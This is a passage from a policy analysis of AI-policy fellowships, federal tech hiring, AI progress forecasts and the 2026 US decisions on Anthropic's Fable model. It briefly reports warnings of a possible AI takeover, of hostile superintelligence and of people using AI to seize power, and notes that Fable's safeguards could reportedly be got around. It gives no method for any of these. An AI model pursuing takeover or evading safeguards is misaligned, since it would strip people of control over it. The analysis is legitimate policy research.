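In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap shrank over time but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began. Higher overall employment among fellows did not explain the gap. The finalists had mostly gone elsewhere, especially to universities, consultancies and law firms.

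But 57 per cent of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards, so a programme that took credit for all of its alumni's government jobs would have greatly overstated its effect. A 30-point gain is still large. If it applied to Horizon's first 80 fellows, about 24 more of them would have held government jobs the year after their fellowships than if they had narrowly missed out.

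The real number could be higher or lower. AI specialists can earn so much in industry that fewer of them might enter government without a fellowship, which would make a fellowship's effect larger. But the effect could be smaller because agencies can directly hire people from some of the programmes in the study when their terms end, while Horizon's agency fellows have to find a federal hiring route. The study also counts only government jobs, so its results can't be compared directly with Horizon's 90 per cent.

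One weakness of the comparison is that some finalists missed out because no agency placed them, and any shortcomings that put agencies off might also have hurt their later applications. Difference-in-differences does not remove a difference that matters only once people start applying for government jobs. Linos and colleagues also cannot tell why fellowships work. One likely reason is that fellows bypass ordinary federal hiring, which took 98 days on average according to the 2020 figures they cite, more than twice as long as in the private sector.

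Horizon could run a similar test, since its graders already mark applications to a common standard. It could compare the lowest-ranked applicants it admitted with the highest-ranked ones it rejected, and check their jobs after one, three and five years. Several cohorts combined might provide 60 people in each group. If 80 per cent of the fellows and 50 per cent of the others were working in government or policy, the margin of error on that 30-point gap would be about 16 points, so the test could detect a large effect but not a small one. AAAS, which places more than 250 fellows a year, could get a much more precise estimate.

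Horizon directs some of the people who narrowly miss selection for the fellowship to its other programmes. If the Career Accelerator helps them into policy, their careers will look more like those of fellows, and comparing the two groups will make the fellowship seem less effective than it is. To account for this, Horizon would need to record who received other help and report their careers separately.

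Researchers could use the same approach to study decisions. Horizon reports more demand from hiring managers than it can meet, so some offices presumably want a fellow and don't get one. Researchers could compare these offices with those that got fellows by counting the AI bills each group introduces, or by having experts rate members' questions at hearings without knowing which offices had fellows. This could show whether the two groups behave differently, though it would not prove that a fellow wrote a particular clause.

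### The AI talent surge of 2023 and 2024

The federal government's own recruitment drive, the Biden administration's "AI talent surge", grew out of the October 2023 executive order and was several times larger than any Horizon or TechCongress cohort. By April 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people into AI and "AI-enabling" roles and planned to hire over 500 more in fiscal year 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Here’s how the government’s AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024). In November 2024, OPM (2024) reported that more than 250 AI practitioners had started work over the past year.

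The task force behind the surge wanted to build regulatory and policy capacity as well as improve government services, but the work officials later described was mostly on services. Bennett reported for TIME, in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that recruits used AI to look for ways to cut waiting times at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans keep track of their medical care. Based on that description, few of the 250 would count as policy specialists.

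Most of the recruits left government soon after the new president took office. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who helped to hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year, told TIME in spring 2025 that about 10 per cent of them, or roughly 25 people, were still in the federal government. This is one person's estimate, and Quirarte had resigned 23 days into the new administration. But several other former officials told Bennett that most of the recruits had quickly been forced out, so it is probably true that few remained, even if the percentage is not exact.

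The recruits were vulnerable to dismissal because they were new. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, dismissed hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed terms. Others lost their jobs when Musk's team took over the U.S. Digital Service and closed 18F, an office that helped agencies build online services. The dismissals were part of a wider policy. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Executive Actions Reshaped Probationary Employment Rules and Reduced Staff Levels* (2026) that many agencies had cut their probationary and trial staff since January 2025 in response to presidential directives.

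The administration still wanted AI expertise. On 3 April 2025 its budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies to recruit people with experience of designing and deploying AI systems, although the agencies had just dismissed people with that kind of experience. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the White House's AI office under Biden, expected many specialists to think twice about government work after the dismissals.

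The AI recruits who left were a small part of a much larger loss of federal technology staff. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) found in OPM's data that 19,519 technology, data and telecommunications staff left between 20 January and the end of 2025. Agencies hired only about 2,300 in that period, for a net loss of 17,228. Only about 450 of the departures were layoffs. Many others retired, resigned or accepted the administration's offer of paid leave before resigning. Some of those who left told reporters they had gone because of a toxic workplace or the threat of a layoff, so not all of the departures recorded as voluntary were freely chosen.

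The departures stalled the overhaul of a disease-tracking system and slowed the modernisation of the tax agency's computers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, which draws on agencies' lists of AI uses from 2023 to 2025, still found that adoption had accelerated significantly. But most of it was in a handful of large agencies, and a shortage of skilled staff helped hold back the rest.

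### What has replaced it

The administration's main replacement is the US Tech Force, which offers early-career technologists two-year posts. It had attracted 6,000 applications by early February 2026, about one for every six people who had expressed interest in the first month. OPM began passing candidates to agencies around April. By May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work. About 60 had started by June. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that on 17 November Kupor, OPM's director, put the number at "just about 500 engineers", half the goal for the first cohort.

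Kupor said the programme was going really well, and OPM still expects to reach 1,000. Some officials blame old procedures for the slow start. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said the paperwork took too long even after the Tech Force had found recruits. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and was put on leave for a time as a result. Direct hire removes that preference, as it did for the US institute's evaluators, so the Tech Force seems to have kept a rule that special hiring powers let agencies avoid.

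OPM has also created versions of the Tech Force for particular departments. NASA Force began in March 2026, and the Pentagon has its own recruitment drive under the Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Kupor plans more. The U.S. Digital Corps, a federal technology fellowship from before 2025, has also survived and graduated its largest class yet in July (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

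The Tech Force has already brought in about twice as many people as the AI talent surge, but its 500 recruits offset only 3 per cent of agencies' net loss of technology staff in 2025. It also brings in less experience, because it recruits people near the start of their careers, while the surge hired AI experts, some of whom had left private sector jobs to join.

The new recruitment may help reverse the loss of younger staff, who were hit heavily by the cuts. The share of federal employees under 30 dropped from 8.9 to 7.9 per cent, according to Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service. Stier also told reporters that some of the new programmes duplicated teams the administration had closed, and that he feared the administration would fill the gaps with loyalists. The first recruits started in spring 2026, and OPM won't learn how many want to stay until their two-year terms end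 in spring 2028.

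## Whether these people are placed to act if AI progress is rapid

Some forecasters expect AI systems to surpass the best human AI researchers by the time the first Tech Force recruits finish their terms. If they are right, governments will soon face years of AI progress within months, and will have to respond with the staff they already have.

### The argument for early placement

People who want specialists in government early argue that rapid AI progress would leave no time to recruit them. A new adviser has to find a post, get a security clearance, learn how the office works and earn the trust of the people who run it, so important decisions would fall to people who had already done this.

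*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI took over AI research and a century of technological progress took place in less than a decade. The people in charge when the fast period began would probably stay in charge for much of it, because political terms last years and replacing a leader takes months or years. They would also depend on what they already knew, because they might not learn or change their beliefs quickly enough. Forethought therefore wants governments to reform hiring procedures that reject skilled applicants for lack of formal qualifications, and to raise salaries for experts in AI policy, hardware governance and information security.

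Forethought also warns that waiting for certainty would leave it too late to prepare, and argues that much of the preparation would sacrifice little if the fast period never comes. A fellowship would sacrifice little money, since 35 Horizon fellows cost at most $5.4 million a year at 2027 rates. The greater loss may be the fellows' time, which some of them could have spent on research into making AI safe.

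The paper is mostly about people who hold power, such as politicians and company heads. It supports placing advisers only if those people listen to them, and Forethought is not optimistic that they will. It says officials choose advisers largely for "personal acquaintance, loyalty, and ideological conformity". That could be a reason to start early, because acquaintance takes time, but it also means an expert who arrives early enough may still have no influence.

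Forethought considers a major objection, that almost all of this preparation could wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If such a system were hostile, no other preparation would matter, and if it did what its makers intended, it could solve the remaining problems better than any official. Forethought accepts this for problems that will probably come late, such as nanotechnology, but replies that some dangers will come before AI can help with them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize power. Some opportunities will also disappear. The United States and China might agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will build it first, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

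The reply is convincing for decisions governments already face, such as whether to restrict a new model. It is less convincing for routine analysis, which AI may soon do well enough to reduce the need for human specialists. Forethought itself recommends AI policy advisers and AI tutors for politicians. In 2025, however, it found that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful public models. Changing the rules on access and showing colleagues how to use the models would be a good job for a technical specialist.

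### Fellowship timetables and the pace of AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, they would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months. The table below compares this growth with a doubling time of seven months, close to the average for 2019 to 2025.

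| Period | Length | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average federal hire (2020 figure) | 98 days | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Horizon's August deadline to a summer start | 9 to 10 months | 5.7 to 6.9 times | 2.4 to 2.7 times |
| One-year placement | 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Two-year placement | 24 months | 102 times | 11 times |

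In November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. A sixfold increase would take that to about 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, and a hundredfold increase to 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

The two-year figure is an extrapolation, and small errors in the doubling time change it a lot. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a pseudonymous analyst called ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10 per cent either way would put growth over two years between about 67 times and 170 times.

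A time horizon a hundred times longer also doesn't make a model a hundred times more capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The fastest progress has been on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Designing evaluations is a large part of the work of staff at the UK and US institutes, so AI does not yet seem able to replace them. A fellow's knowledge of what models can do may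 be out of date before the placement starts, but knowing how to design a good test or get a clause into a bill should stay useful for longer.

Even specialists who follow AI full-time struggle to keep up. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the January forecast much too conservative. November's estimate of 27 hours is not far above that forecast. METR had added harder tasks by then, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but the forecast may have been better than Cotra thought.

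The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its dates repeatedly within one fellowship cycle. One milestone it forecasts is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's estimate for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

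The group's November forecast was more dramatic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a less than 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

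Others expect slower progress. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up that also covers many sceptics. According to Forethought's paper, an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century and might well begin within a decade.

Another cohort of fellows would be much more useful if rapid progress is a few years away than if it has already begun. Applications for Horizon's next cohort closed ten weeks before the November forecast, and most of its fellows will start in summer 2027. On the AI Futures Project's dates, they would start at about the same time as superhuman AI researchers arrive, with little time to earn trust first. People already in government, including former fellows, would matter much more. If Patel is right, the 2027 and 2028 cohorts could finish their fellowships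 and move into permanent jobs before superintelligence arrives.

### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The American government had to make a very quick decision about a frontier model in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable to the public on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House of concerns that people could get around the model's safeguards. By Friday morning, Scott Bessent, Sean Cairncross, Susie Wiles and other senior officials were meeting about it, according to Cai and Haslett's Politico article *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026).

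Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, including in several tense calls with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The administration then imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw it. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Officials therefore had no earlier case to follow and no established point at which to consult technical staff.

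The official explanation was partly about trust. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the model's vulnerabilities. Specialists can judge whether a safeguard works, but senior officials were also judging whether they could trust the company.

The US institute had apparently tested the model only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly knew what the model could do. Yet Fall is not on Politico's list, as relayed by Transformer, of the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list includes Bessent, Cairncross, the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, three White House aides, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for export controls. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and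 administration officials the following Monday. If that was 15 June, the specialists' meetings with the company came after the decision to restrict its models.

Senior officials also drove the effort to restore access. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic, while Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, argued for terms more favourable to industry. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The institute's staff may have had more influence at this stage, because Anthropic later cited their favourable view of its safeguards.

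These events complicate the argument for early placement. The government already had capable specialists who had tested the model, but senior officials acted after a warning from the head of a company. In *The week that changed AI*, Nolan (2026) also traces the crackdown to Jassy's call. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and a person familiar with its discussions told Politico that it was responding to the administration's request for feedback. So officials did want technical advice, and at least some of it came from outside the government. The published accounts don't show whether officials trusted Amazon more or the institute had privately told them much the same thing.

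There is less evidence about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the administration delayed and then approved. Transformer reports that the institute was only peripherally involved in that case too, but does not name the people who made the decision.

The next decision may involve different agencies. Trump's order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to a letter from Senator Budd's office. In October, Reuters described the institute as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, but a specialist who wants to influence which models the government scrutinises might now do better at one of the three agencies named in the order.

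### Closer access in Britain

When Jade Leung was both the UK institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, she gave the institute a direct link to the head of government, which Fall lacked in Washington. Transformer also reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation.

The institute (AISI) has kept its access since Leung stopped being an adviser, as its November letter to Andy Burnham showed. Its staff were well placed to write the letter because they study how well AI systems can carry out AI research and how people can control systems that may not behave as intended. Those are the abilities and safeguards that would matter most if AI began to speed up its own development.

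In the United States, Paul Christiano, one of the best-known government specialists, has been giving his warnings in public. Christiano, who was the US institute's head of AI safety as of July, gave three days of talks in November and a podcast interview with Patel. He predicted very rapid progress very soon and a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He may have told officials the same thing privately, but no American leader is known to have responded as Burnham did to the British letter.

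Britain, however, has not faced the same test. Burnham was announcing principles and diplomatic plans, so his advisers had weeks to contribute. The institute's access to him might matter less if he had only a day to decide whether to force a company to withdraw a model. He also has much less power over American developers than the White House does, as the institute's temporary loss of access in September showed.

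### What specialists need besides expertise

The American specialists had little say in June, despite their technical knowledge and government jobs. To be useful in a fast decision, a specialist must also be senior enough to get into the meeting and have either some authority or access to someone who does. Specialists may need a clearance to read the evidence. They must also be politically acceptable to the officials in charge and still be in the job when the decision is made.

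None of the routes gives specialists much authority of their own, but they differ more on the other conditions.

| Route | Experience | Clearance | Political acceptability | Current knowledge | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellow in government | From 3 years, or a PhD | May have to wait for one | Depends on the host | Varies widely | 12 months, renewable |
| Horizon Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 15 years or more | Horizon prefers people who have one | Depends on the host | Fresher on arrival if hiring is quick | Fixed term |
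| TechCongress fellow | 2 to 8 years or more | Depends on the office | Good with both parties | Broad, but not centred on frontier models | About 7 to 10 months |
| US institute staff | Includes a former OpenAI team leader | Depends on the post | Weak with the White House in 2026 | Strong, from testing new models | Up to 4 years on some appointments |
| UK institute staff | Includes former company research leaders | Hard for recent arrivals in Britain | Strong at present | Strong, from testing new models | Often 2 years |

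Some of these conditions conflict. The people who know most about the newest models usually work for the companies that build them, and those ties can make them unacceptable to officials, as Collin Burns apparently found at the US institute. People who already have a clearance have often spent years in national security, which few AI engineers have done.

Staying in post can also conflict with keeping up with the technology. An engineer who left an AI company two years ago may know how government works but have no direct experience of building current models. Staff at the two institutes partly avoid this problem because companies keep giving them new models to test. A fellow in a congressional office has no such access and must rely on published research and former colleagues.

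### Senior and faster routes

Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship addresses several of these problems, including the long wait between application and placement. If a fellow started three months after applying, AI time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 in that time at METR's latest rate, compared with nearly seven over the regular programme's ten-month wait.

The programme can't make a fellow one of the president's trusted advisers. Most of the people who dealt with Fable were political appointees, and their influence came from their office or their relationship with the president. A senior fellow could brief only those appointees who wanted a briefing. Keeping the fellow would also be difficult, because few federal jobs could match the salary.

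Agencies could also update their current specialists' knowledge, which would be quicker than recruiting new people, who would have to go through the slow process of getting a clearance and earning trust. The institutes could brief former fellows who now work elsewhere in government whenever a major model comes out. Forethought suggests that governments start training staff to use AI now, waive some restrictions on the tools, and negotiate confidentiality agreements with the main developers.

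Forethought also proposes that governments agree in advance on a sign that the fast period has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, each advance might seem too modest to justify a response. Specialists would have to work out how to measure that share, which is hard because companies hold much of the evidence. Agencies could use the same trigger to call back former fellows who still had clearances and had agreed to return. Those with private jobs could come back part-time as special government employees.

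### What advisers can do without deciding

People who don't make the final decision can still affect which options are available. In June the administration used export controls, an area of law that specialists had worked on for years. Kessler oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, where a Horizon fellow had earlier studied export controls. No published account connects that fellow with the decision on Fable, but the example shows that a fairly junior specialist can work in the right office well before anyone knows how important that office will be.

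Senior officials also leave much of the detail to others. After the government restricts a model, someone has to work out what the company must fix and test whether it has done so. Those judgements affect how long a restriction lasts and whether it reduces the danger, and few cabinet members could make them without help.

In Congress, work that has no effect at first may become useful later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that policy sometimes changes in short bursts after long quiet periods. He credited the idea to Caleb Watney of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds Transformer. Bullock thought Congress might do little until "some scary thing happens" and then suddenly want to strengthen the US institute.

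If rapid AI progress prompts Congress to legislate, lawmakers will probably start with existing drafts, such as Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act, and they will turn to people they already know. A fellow who helped with a failed bill in 2026 and then joined a committee's permanent staff could have far more influence on the next version, even if the fellow did not foresee the event that revived it.

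This is a good reason to keep placing people in Congress, where even urgent bills usually take weeks. It applies less to the White House, which took about a day to act on Fable. Advisers there would need to have options ready before the crisis and know an official who would ask for them. The fellowships can help people prepare and meet some of these officials, but a fellow who arrives in summer 2027 may have only a few months to do both if the fastest forecasts are right.
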